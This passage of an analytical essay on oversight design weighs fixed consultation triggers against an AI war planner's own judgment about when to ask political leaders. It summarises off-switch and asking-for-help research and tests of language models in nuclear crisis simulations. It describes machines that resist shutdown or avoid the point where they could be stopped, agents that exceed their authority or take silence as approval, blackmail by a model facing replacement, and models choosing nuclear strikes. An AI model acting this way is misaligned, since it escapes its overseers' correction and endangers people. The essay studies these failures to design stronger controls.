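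This approach suits A's leaders, who gave the planner four aims but never said how much of one to give up for another. A planner built this way would try to learn these trade-offs. If the head of government refused the radar strike, citing the vote in C's parliament, the planner would learn that C matters more to her than it had assumed, and would ask sooner about the next flight from C's bases.

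Engineers can't get this benefit by making the planner as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from, as a war planner does. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, likewise note that a robot that is too uncertain always waits, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but she would find it practically useless.

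They also changed the game to last many rounds, which weakened the robot's reason to obey. Suppose the robot proposes a harmful action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it might find a better one, so it stays on and makes another proposal. They addressed this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. If the human could have said "wait" but still chooses "shut down", the robot has no reason to stay on. A's leaders need the same distinction. "Don't bomb the radar" and "stop the campaign" should be separate replies, so that the planner can't interpret an order to stop the campaign as just a strong objection to one strike.

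### Leaders who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the human knows her own interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the child's judgment is poor.

They modelled milder failings with a "noisily rational" human, who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait is:

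> (variance of the belief) × (how closely her choice follows the action's value) − (size of the expected value) × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The first term favours waiting when the robot is uncertain and the human is sensible. The second favours acting alone when the robot is confident about the action and expects her to interfere. If the second term is larger, a robot that wants only the best for her acts without letting her decide.

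The same thing happens in the radar case if the leaders give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, whether the strike is good or bad. Asking is then worth 7 − 29 × p, and the planner asks only when p is between about 1.7 and 24 per cent, instead of between 1 and 80. Above 24 per cent it holds, because the leaders would approve a tenth of the bad strikes and each would lose 200. At 1.5 per cent it bombs the radar without asking, though it would have consulted leaders who were always right. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the off-switch game in a similar form, with one probability for what the human prefers and another for whether she decides rationally.

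So a planner that learned that ministers were tired and approved requests without scrutiny would have a reason to ask them less. It might be right on average, but A's leaders would lose decisions to the planner because of how it assessed them, and they might not find out.

The noisy model also assumes that leaders rarely make large mistakes, but American leaders made one in Korea in 1950, when they dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. A planner that took the model literally would trust leaders' approval most when the stakes were highest.

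### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The head of government may know that B's foreign minister wants to talk on Thursday, while the planner may know that the radar began transmitting on a new frequency this morning. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied deference when neither side sees everything. They found that even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by acting without deferring to her.

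In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether it has received code for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
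| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 always refuses, because she can't tell harmless code from code that will crash her computer. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. This causes a small loss for some users of version 2.0, but users of version 1.0 no longer miss out on a gain of 3.

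Garber and colleagues also proved that the AI can always defer without lowering the expected result if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, in some games telling the human more or letting the two exchange a limited message made the AI defer less often, rather than more, under the best joint strategy.

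For A, this is another reason to put the evidence in the request. A leader who can read everything the planner knows about the radar is like the fully informed human. If she has only five minutes and one page, she is closer to the user with version 1.0, and a planner built only to get the best results could conclude that it should sometimes decide for her. Garber and colleagues assume that asking itself has no downside and that the human and the AI interact only once, so a real campaign could be better or worse than their examples.

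### A planner that is sure and wrong

The planner has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain about what the leaders want. Once it becomes certain, it stops asking, which does little harm if it has learned their wishes correctly but leaves it acting without their answer in the cases where it most needs one if it hasn't.

Ordinary learning could produce such a planner even if its arithmetic were correct. Suppose that A's leaders have received 200 requests to bomb radars on the island and refused one. The planner concludes that they disapprove of such strikes 0.5 per cent of the time. It then treats the radar on B's mainland as the same kind of target, applies that figure and strikes without asking. Another 1,000 approvals on the island would make the planner more confident without making its estimate for the mainland any more accurate.

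*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could have this effect. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so it calculates that the bad outcome is worth 54 and takes the gamble whatever the human tells it.

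The faulty machine meets the bad outcome in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human is better off without any machine. Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine treats her order as accidental and calculates that stopping would waste a large gain.

Carey then gave the machine separate code that always carries out an order to shut down. The human could now ask for the safe action and stop any machine that disobeyed, which raised the expected result to 0.9. In a further version, the machine could take a route that avoided the point where the human could stop it. The faulty machine took that route, and the expected result became negative again. A's release codes resemble the separate code, since they would work even if the planner misjudged the leaders. A planner that looks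 for strikes just outside the list resembles the faulty machine, since it avoids the point where the leaders could stop it.

In a comment under his post with Freedman, Gleave describes an AI system convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. A planner that was certain the head of government wanted the radar destroyed could explain away her refusal in the same way, as the result of a poor briefing or a bad night.

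Others have found gaps in the argument even for uncertain machines. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but be unsure that a human's answer will reveal her actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's message as a signal that the machine has to interpret. It proves that if her rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone, but it does not prove that uncertainty is sufficient.

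One response is to stop relying on uncertainty and make deference a separate objective that outranks the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this for deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and limiting side effects, so the machine can't trade any of them for a better result on its task. This removes the calculation that misled the radar planner, because no gain from the strike could outweigh the duty to defer. Someone would still have to specify when the duty applies, which for A means deciding what the planner must ask about.

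### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The off-switch game concerns one decision. A's planner makes hundreds a day, so it could learn from the answers and ask less often as it came to understand the leaders. But most machine learning methods find out what works by trying it, which is unacceptable if a trial could start a nuclear war.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty as a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low ones, and the agent can't tell which is which from what it has seen. It can't guarantee a good result on its own, so the researchers give it a mentor who, when asked, shows what she would do in that situation.

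*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had already shown that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, arranged so that an answer in one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent can't ask in every group, so it often has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk of catastrophe, but the risks accumulate. If each carried a 0.1 per cent risk, 5,000 wrong guesses would leave less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

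That result holds even under local generalization, an assumption used in both papers. Under this assumption, if the mentor would take an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is nearly as good as what she would do there. The loss from copying her action is at most a fixed number times the distance between the two situations. This distance can combine the type of target, the weapon, the state of the alliance and anything else the agent can measure.

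Local generalization keeps the risk of each wrong guess small, but the risks can still add up. The positive results therefore also assume that the agent knows in advance a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this family is simple enough for an ordinary method to learn if no mistake were fatal.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a record of unfamiliar situations in which it asked, with the mentor's action in each.
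2. In a new situation, an ordinary learning method proposes an action.
3. The agent looks for the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If it is close enough, the agent goes ahead.
5. If it is too far away, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the case to the record.

The agent also asks at random in some familiar situations, to correct its learning method. The learning method keeps the number of wrong actions down, and the distance rule limits the harm each can do. Such a planner might bomb a second ammunition store on the island without asking, because it resembled one the leaders had approved. It would ask about the mainland radar, provided its distance measure treated the mainland as very different from the island.

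Step 3 compares the new case only with cases where the mentor took the proposed action, so the planner may still have to ask about a familiar case. If the leaders had refused ten strikes on mainland radars, an eleventh would be familiar, but the planner would still ask because it would find no similar strike that they had approved.

### What the theorems promise

In this literature, regret is the difference between what the mentor would have achieved and what the agent achieved. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper compares the two from the same starting point, with each facing the consequences of its own decisions. Some earlier definitions judged an agent only on what it did next in whatever situation it had created. Under those definitions, an agent that had ruined everything could score perfectly afterwards, because no later action would make any difference.

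The main theorem is that regret and the number of questions can both be "sublinear" in the number of decisions, which means that they grow more slowly than the number of decisions does. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of decisions, for instance, an agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 times in its first million, so the share of decisions that needed a question would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Sublinear regret likewise means that the average shortfall per decision shrinks toward zero.

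An average is a poor measure of safety when a single error can be fatal, because one nuclear war in a million decisions would hardly change it. The 2024 paper therefore sets a stricter target, "subconstant" regret, which requires the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned number of decisions grows. It proves that a similar algorithm meets this target. The later paper builds its theorem about rewards on a result of this kind. The agent asks less and less over time, without ever having to learn from a disaster.

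The guarantees improve slowly, though. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the theorem's limit on questions grows roughly as the number of decisions raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). A hundred days of A's war would involve 40,000 decisions. With n = 1, the formula gives about 2,800 questions, or 28 a day. With n = 10, which would still be a very crude description of a war, it gives about 24,700, or 247 a day. These figures leave out the theorem's other factors, so they show the trend and do not predict how often a real planner would ask. Plaut and colleagues call the limits "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting the agent with earlier examples could improve them considerably.

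### What war does to the assumptions

The mentor in these proofs has a fixed policy, answers before the agent must act, and sees the situation for herself. A's head of government would not fully meet any of these conditions. Leaders can change their minds, as Kennedy did about a reprisal within four days. If A's leaders take 45 minutes to answer, the planner produces about a dozen more proposals in the meantime, and the situation they are deciding on may have passed. They also see mostly what the planner includes in its request.

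The algorithm records what the mentor did but not how confident she was, which is a problem when a leader is unsure. If the defence minister approves a strike because he can't think of a better idea, his approval becomes a precedent for every similar strike. The planner then stops asking about such strikes, so he can correct the precedent only when the planner happens to ask at random. A's staff could mark doubtful answers as valid for one action only, though this would slow the learning that the theorems rely on.

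The mentor does not have to be perfect, because the theorems compare the agent with her and not with an ideal decision-maker. But a guarantee that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor doesn't help much if she isn't safe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use where no such mentor exists. A's leaders have never fought a nuclear-armed enemy, so nobody can show that they meet this standard.

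An enemy makes the assumptions even harder to meet. The theorems allow an opponent to choose every situation after seeing all that the agent has done, when the family of policies the mentor might be following is especially simple. Even the family of rules of the form "approve if the distance to the nearest hospital is above some limit", where the limit could be any number, is too complex. An opponent who picks each case carefully can keep an ordinary learner guessing about where the limit lies. For such families, the main theorems require some randomness in which situations arise, so that the opponent can influence which cases are likely but can't choose each one exactly. The 2024 paper proves that some of these families remain manageable without the randomness, and leaves the general case open.

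B would have every reason to choose precisely which situation the planner faces. Suppose B wants C to close its bases and has noticed that A bombs a certain type of depot every week without apparent hesitation. B could secretly house visitors from C in one of them. To the planner, the depot would look almost identical to dozens the leaders had approved, so the distance would be small and the planner would not ask. B would have broken local generalization, at least for the facts the planner can observe, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

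Something similar can happen without a trick. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. The two usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description would have to place them far apart. Two coastal radars of the same model may differ only in a buried cable that connects one to B's nuclear warning network. The algorithm needs a measure of distance that reflects this difference, though it does not need a full account of why the difference matters. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem.

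The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of the world, and that the world responds to its actions with fixed probabilities. But B's admirals learn from each attack and change their plans, and A can't see what they have learned. A designer could include B's beliefs in the description of the situation, but the planner would have to estimate them, and each extra number would increase how many questions it might need to ask.

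## Fixed triggers and learned judgment compared

The theorems about asking for help describe an ideal learner. To choose between a fixed list of triggers and the planner's own judgment, A's leaders also need to know how existing AI systems behave. Some experiments have had language models act out international crises, and others have tested whether AI agents stop and ask before risky steps in office work. Neither kind tests a war planner that can consult a head of government, so the results are only indirect evidence for A's choice.

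### Language models in simulated crises

In an early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put one language model in charge of eight invented countries that interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day the model chose from 27 kinds of action for each country, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

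GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used a nuclear weapon. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.13 to 0.21 per cent of their actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear attacks, one of which it justified with "We have it! Let's use it." In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict these jumps.

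Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a player at least threatened an all-out nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to the maximum.

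The figure for GPT-5.2 combines games without a deadline, in which it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time, and games with a deadline, in which it used them every time. It would have seemed restrained to anyone who tested it only without deadlines. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. But A's planner will often face a deadline too, such as the day the garrison runs out of ammunition.

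We can't infer from these rates how often a real planner would use nuclear weapons, because the game gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side that gained enough won outright. Twenty-one games are also too few for firm statistics, as Payne acknowledges. The models had eight options for backing down, from a minor concession to surrender, and never chose any of them, even when they were losing. If A's planner had the same tendency, its requests to the head of government might leave concessions out of the alternatives.

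A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios, in many variants, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers and to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

The gap between the two studies comes partly from what they count. Payne counted games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon at least once, and his two-player games averaged 16 turns. If each player had an independent 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn, 48 per cent of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. Single questions also can't reproduce the pressure of a losing position built up over a dozen turns.

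Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. For escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. That difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, but it is harder to defend a model changing its answer when only the order of the options has changed.

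Judgment can also change with details that should be irrelevant. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models whether a country should launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese.

In another version, where the model's side was already winning and the prompt was in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the instruction was to write it in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

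Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt never mentioned civilians, so the launch rates mean little. The shifts in those rates matter more to A. Its staff might add one line to the planner's instructions, or change the planner's working language, without realising that this changes which actions it refers to political leaders.

### Whether AI agents stop to ask

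The models could not consult anyone in any of these crises. Jensen and colleagues note that the fixed options they gave the models did not include consulting allies or requesting more information. Tests of AI agents doing ordinary work address the question more directly.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave seven models simulated jobs in personnel records and computer operations. In 120 of the 144 cases, the model still needed a piece of information, confirmation of the current state of affairs, or permission before acting. In the other 24, the user had explicitly supplied what it needed. Without special instructions, each model stopped in between 51 and 80 per cent of the cases where it should have.

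Written instructions to pause raised those figures only to between 63 and 83 per cent, and they made some models carry out far fewer of the permitted tasks. GPT-4o's total fell from 19 of 24 to one. Two Claude models reacted similarly, while GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both counts. A's staff therefore couldn't know how telling their planner to "be more careful" would affect it until they tested it.

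The best results came from software outside the model that checked each action before it took effect. With this check, 87.5 to 91 per cent of the hazardous cases ended in a stop, and 75 to 92 per cent of the permitted tasks went ahead. Most of the check was a fixed list of requirements, but a second model judged whether the user had given permission. The researchers built the check and the test cases around the same three kinds of gap, so the results show how a list performs on problems it was designed to catch.

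Agents in 2026 tests sometimes exceeded their authorized scope, and Rabanser and colleagues (cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian) found that this fault persisted as the agents' accuracy improved. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes a version of the fault that matters for defaults on silence, in which an agent reaches a decision that needs human approval and treats delay, silence or work pressure as approval. The agent passes if it only gathers evidence, drafts recommendations or requests confirmation until the responsible person decides. A's staff could hold the planner to the same standard during exercises in which nobody answers.

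A planner also has to know how wrong it might be in order to judge when to ask. Payne compared the models' forecasts with what their opponents did, on a scale where standing down is 0, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. When models underestimated an opponent, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average, more than the distance from standing down to nuclear signalling.

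The models sometimes identified a danger and then disregarded it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn threatened an all-out nuclear attack. In another, it noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out attack and won. A's planner could likewise record in its log that a strike might alarm B and then carry it out without asking.

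### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they word a law. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards, for the case in front of it. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth the effort when similar cases come up often. Standards suit rare or varied conduct, because working out detailed rules for cases that may never arise wastes effort.

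This seems to favour learned judgment, since attacks on radars that may warn of nuclear war are very rare. But a court can decide what a standard requires after the harm is done. When it punishes one reckless driver, other drivers learn what "reasonable" means. Nobody would be able to correct a planner's judgment after it had started a nuclear war. The planner would also be interpreting a standard meant to restrain it, which puts it in the driver's position rather than the court's.

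A consultation trigger has a narrower purpose than a speed limit because it determines only who decides. If the trigger is "any target on B's mainland", the head of government decides whether A should bomb the radar, and she can weigh everything she knows about the case. A crude trigger therefore does less harm than a crude ban. If the trigger covers a harmless strike, A loses some time, whereas a ban would prevent the strike. Strikes on nuclear radars are rare, but the question of whether an action needs a political decision comes up 400 times a day, so by Kaplow's reasoning it is worth answering in advance.

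### What a fixed list offers

A can test a list before the war, which is the list's most practical advantage. An engineer can feed the software coordinates from all along B's coast and see whether it asks about each target on land. Checking the planner's judgment would require a long record. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of disapproval is below 1 per cent, the threshold above which asking about the radar was worthwhile, A would need about 300 similar strikes in a row without an objection. A has never bombed the mainland, so it has no such record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states more generally that nobody has a method to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

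A fixed list of triggers would lose this advantage if the planner checked its own actions against the list. Militaries want agents built on language models because they interpret loose instructions and act on their own initiative, including by deciding when to seek human input. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that these same features make human judgment ineffective wherever the agents operate.

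An agent told to ask before striking "B's mainland" would have to interpret those words too, and might decide that a sandbank didn't count as mainland. The check should therefore be built into the network that demands release codes. Davidovic goes further and concludes that militaries can't justifiably use some of these agents to manage lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. That would probably rule out A's planner even if it had a list of triggers.

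A list also makes it clearer who is responsible. If A's leaders signed a list that omitted neutral ships, they are answerable for the omission. If the list included neutral ships and the planner boarded one without consulting them, the fault lies with whoever built or ran the software. With learned judgment, the leaders can say that the planner never consulted them, and the developer can say that it consulted them as often as its specification required. Parliament would have trouble finding anyone who had decided that boarding this ship didn't require consultation. Leaders can still evade some questions by leaving actions off the list, but an inquiry can at least read the list and see what they omitted.

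### What the enemy learns

A can tell B about a fixed trigger. Suppose A sends word through a neutral embassy that only its head of government or defence minister can authorise a strike on B's mainland. B's generals then have a reason to believe that A is deliberately avoiding such strikes, and they can compare the claim with where A's bombs fall. The coastline is the kind of conspicuous limit that Schelling thought enemies could keep to without a treaty.

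B could learn about the planner's judgment only from its past behaviour, which is a risky guide. In one of Payne's deadline games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

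Announcing the trigger is also dangerous. If B believes that the head of government approves every strike on its mainland, it will think she approved a strike caused by a navigation error. Similarly, when a player in Payne's games had a simulated accident, that player knew it was a mistake, but the opponent saw only the attack. A would need a fast way to tell B about a mistake, and B would need a reason to believe the message.

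B could also exploit what it learns. If it knows that approval can take 45 minutes, it can keep its missile launchers on the mainland and move them every half hour. If it knows that an estimate of ten civilian deaths triggers a request, it has a reason to keep ten civilians near every depot. A could therefore announce the entries on territory and nuclear forces, and keep the casualty limits, deadlines and order of deputies secret.

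The wording of the announcement also matters. Saying that only the head of government or the defence minister can order an action leaves B uncertain whether A will strike, while saying that A will not take the action invites B to take advantage. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 credibly held back, so its opponents treated escalation as safe, and it lost all four games it played against other models.

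A learned judge has its own advantage, because B can't easily work out which actions will be delayed. It may also cope better with unforeseen situations, with plans that fall just outside a list's wording, and with changes that make a list out of date. If B's missile submarines get a longer-range missile, they may patrol 300 miles from the coast, where a list entry for submarines within 100 miles would no longer protect them. A planner that had read about the new missile might extend the protection to them that same week.

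### The case for a more capable planner

Supporters of learned judgment can argue that these experiments only show the faults of present models. Officials who write lists make mistakes too, as Washington did in Korea when its limits protected the Manchurian border but not the 38th parallel. A planner that had read every cable from C and every speech in its parliament might recognise that an ordinary tanker flight had become a political issue this week, which a list would be unlikely to include.

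Some evidence suggests that training can improve judgment in situations it didn't cover. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, had a model write its own training exercises from a document that described how it should behave. The exercises came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action. The model trained only on short written dilemmas, but it also behaved better in longer tasks where it used software tools. In one test, it acted as an office email agent that was about to be replaced, and its rate of harmful actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent. It rarely refused harmless requests before or after the training.

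A could use the same method to teach consultation. One pair of exercises might describe the same flight from C, with one set a week before the vote on the bases and the other a week after. Diplomats would mark which of the two needed a decision.

But the model improved less on another test in the same study, which measured how far it carried out harmful requests. Its score there fell only from 22.6 to 14.8. None of the tests involved a war or an enemy trying to deceive the model. Agents that had otherwise become more accurate also still took unauthorised actions, which suggests that skill at a task does not automatically make an agent more willing to ask. A's new planner could be much better than its predecessor at predicting what B's admirals will do, yet consult A's leaders no more often.

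Even perfect prediction would not settle who should decide. If the planner correctly forecasts that the head of government would approve the strike, she still hasn't approved it. Having to decide might change her mind, as it changed Kennedy's over the U-2, and she is the person A's voters can remove from office. She can delegate a class of decisions to the planner, but she should do so knowingly, by changing an entry on the list. The planner shouldn't take over those decisions because it has become confident about her views.

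A list also does little harm when the planner's judgment is excellent, because A loses only the time spent on listed requests that nobody needed to see. But the list may be the only thing that stops the planner from bombing the radar if its judgment is poor in a way that no test revealed.

### Fifty actions that need a decision

Whether a fixed list of triggers or a learned judge works better can depend on how familiar the conditions are. In an invented example, 50 of the planner's 4,000 proposals over ten days need a political decision. The list catches 40 of them. The learned judge, a model trained to recognise such proposals, catches 48 if conditions resemble those it was trained on, but only 30 if they don't. The planner could use either one alone, or consult political leaders whenever either one flags a proposal.

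| Arrangement | Misses in familiar conditions | Misses in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 10 | 10 |
| Learned judge alone | 2 | 20 |
| Either can demand consultation, independent errors | 0.4 on average | 4 on average |
| Either can demand consultation, errors overlap as much as possible | 2 | 10 |

In unfamiliar conditions the judge misses 20 of the 50 actions that need a decision, or 40 per cent. If its errors are independent of the list's, it also misses 40 per cent of the 10 actions that the list misses, so the two together miss 4. If its 20 misses include all 10 of the list's, the two together still miss 10. However much their errors overlap, the two together never miss more actions than the better of them would alone.

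The judge alone does better than the list alone only when a small enough share of the war is unfamiliar. If u is that share, the judge misses 2 × (1 − u) + 20 × u actions and the list misses 10. If all misses are equally harmful, the judge does better until u reaches about 44 per cent. If a miss in unfamiliar conditions does five times as much harm as one in familiar conditions, the judge does better only until u reaches about 14 per cent. A's leaders will not know the share in advance, and B will try to increase it.

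The comparison favors the list by assuming that it works as well in unfamiliar conditions as in expected ones. That is true of an entry about B's coastline, but it may not be true of an entry about known types of weapon. If the list caught only 25 of the 50 actions in unfamiliar conditions, it would do worse than the judge. Together they would miss 10 actions if their errors were independent, and 20 if the list missed every action the judge missed.

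The list's errors and the judge's are unlikely to be independent unless A works to make them so. If both rely on the same target database, both will miss the school in the old warehouse. If A trains the judge on examples taken from the list, it will learn to recognise what the list already covers. A should train it mainly on cases that no entry covers, and the people who label those cases should include diplomats who had no part in writing the list. The judge should also read sources that the list doesn't use, such as C's newspapers.

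### Adding requests but never waiving them

In the combined design, the order network first compares every proposal with the list. A listed action goes to the leaders, and the judge can't stop that request. The judge then reads the remaining proposals, along with the plans they belong to, and can hold any of them and send the leaders a request. It has no release codes, so it can't approve anything.

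If the judge could also waive listed requests, it would decide every proposal and the list would have no effect. This might save time, but in unfamiliar conditions misses would rise from between 0 and 10 back to 20.

The judge should be a separate model from the planner, and A should never reward the planner for getting proposals past the judge. A can also run the judge five times on each proposal and send a request if at least one run results in a decision to ask. The tests by Jensen and colleagues suggest that answers to the same question vary enough for this to help. Repeated runs would not correct an error that the judge makes every time. The most consistent model in their escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

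The combined design produces more false alarms. If the list flags 3 per cent of proposals, as before, 3,880 of the 4,000 proposals made in ten days pass it. Ten of those need a decision. If the judge wrongly stops 2 per cent of the other 3,870 (another invented rate), it produces about 77 false alarms, or nearly eight a day. At 20 minutes each, they take about two and a half hours of the leaders' day, on top of the four hours the list already takes.

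In unfamiliar conditions with independent errors, those 77 false alarms come with six extra catches, so the leaders handle about 13 false alarms for each extra catch, which takes a little over four hours. That time is well spent if one of the six caught actions would have brought State D into the war. If the errors overlap completely, the leaders spend the same time and catch nothing extra. The false-alarm rate could also be much higher than 2 per cent. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's best results, their external check still blocked two of the 24 permitted tasks, and at that rate A's judge would produce more than 300 false alarms in ten days. Their permitted tasks closely resembled the hazardous ones, so routine naval work might produce fewer.

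A deputy could screen the judge's requests first. At two minutes each, 83 requests over ten days would take about 17 minutes a day, and only the serious ones would reach the head of government. The deputy would sometimes dismiss a request that the head of government would have wanted to see. This matters less than dismissing a request about a listed action, because without the judge the request would not have been made.

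The judge's requests also need their own default for when nobody answers. The judge can flag any action, so if flagged actions had to wait for an answer, a faulty judge could halt the whole campaign, and so could B by jamming the link. A could instead give its leaders 30 minutes to veto a flagged action, then let it go ahead and send them a report. Listed actions would still need authorization. The list's exception for approaching missiles would also apply to the judge's requests.

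Requests from the judge can also improve the list. If the judge had stopped the boarding of State D's cargo ship and the leaders had agreed that they wanted to decide, A's staff could have written the entry on neutral ships the same day. The next boarding would then have gone to the leaders even if the judge had let it through.
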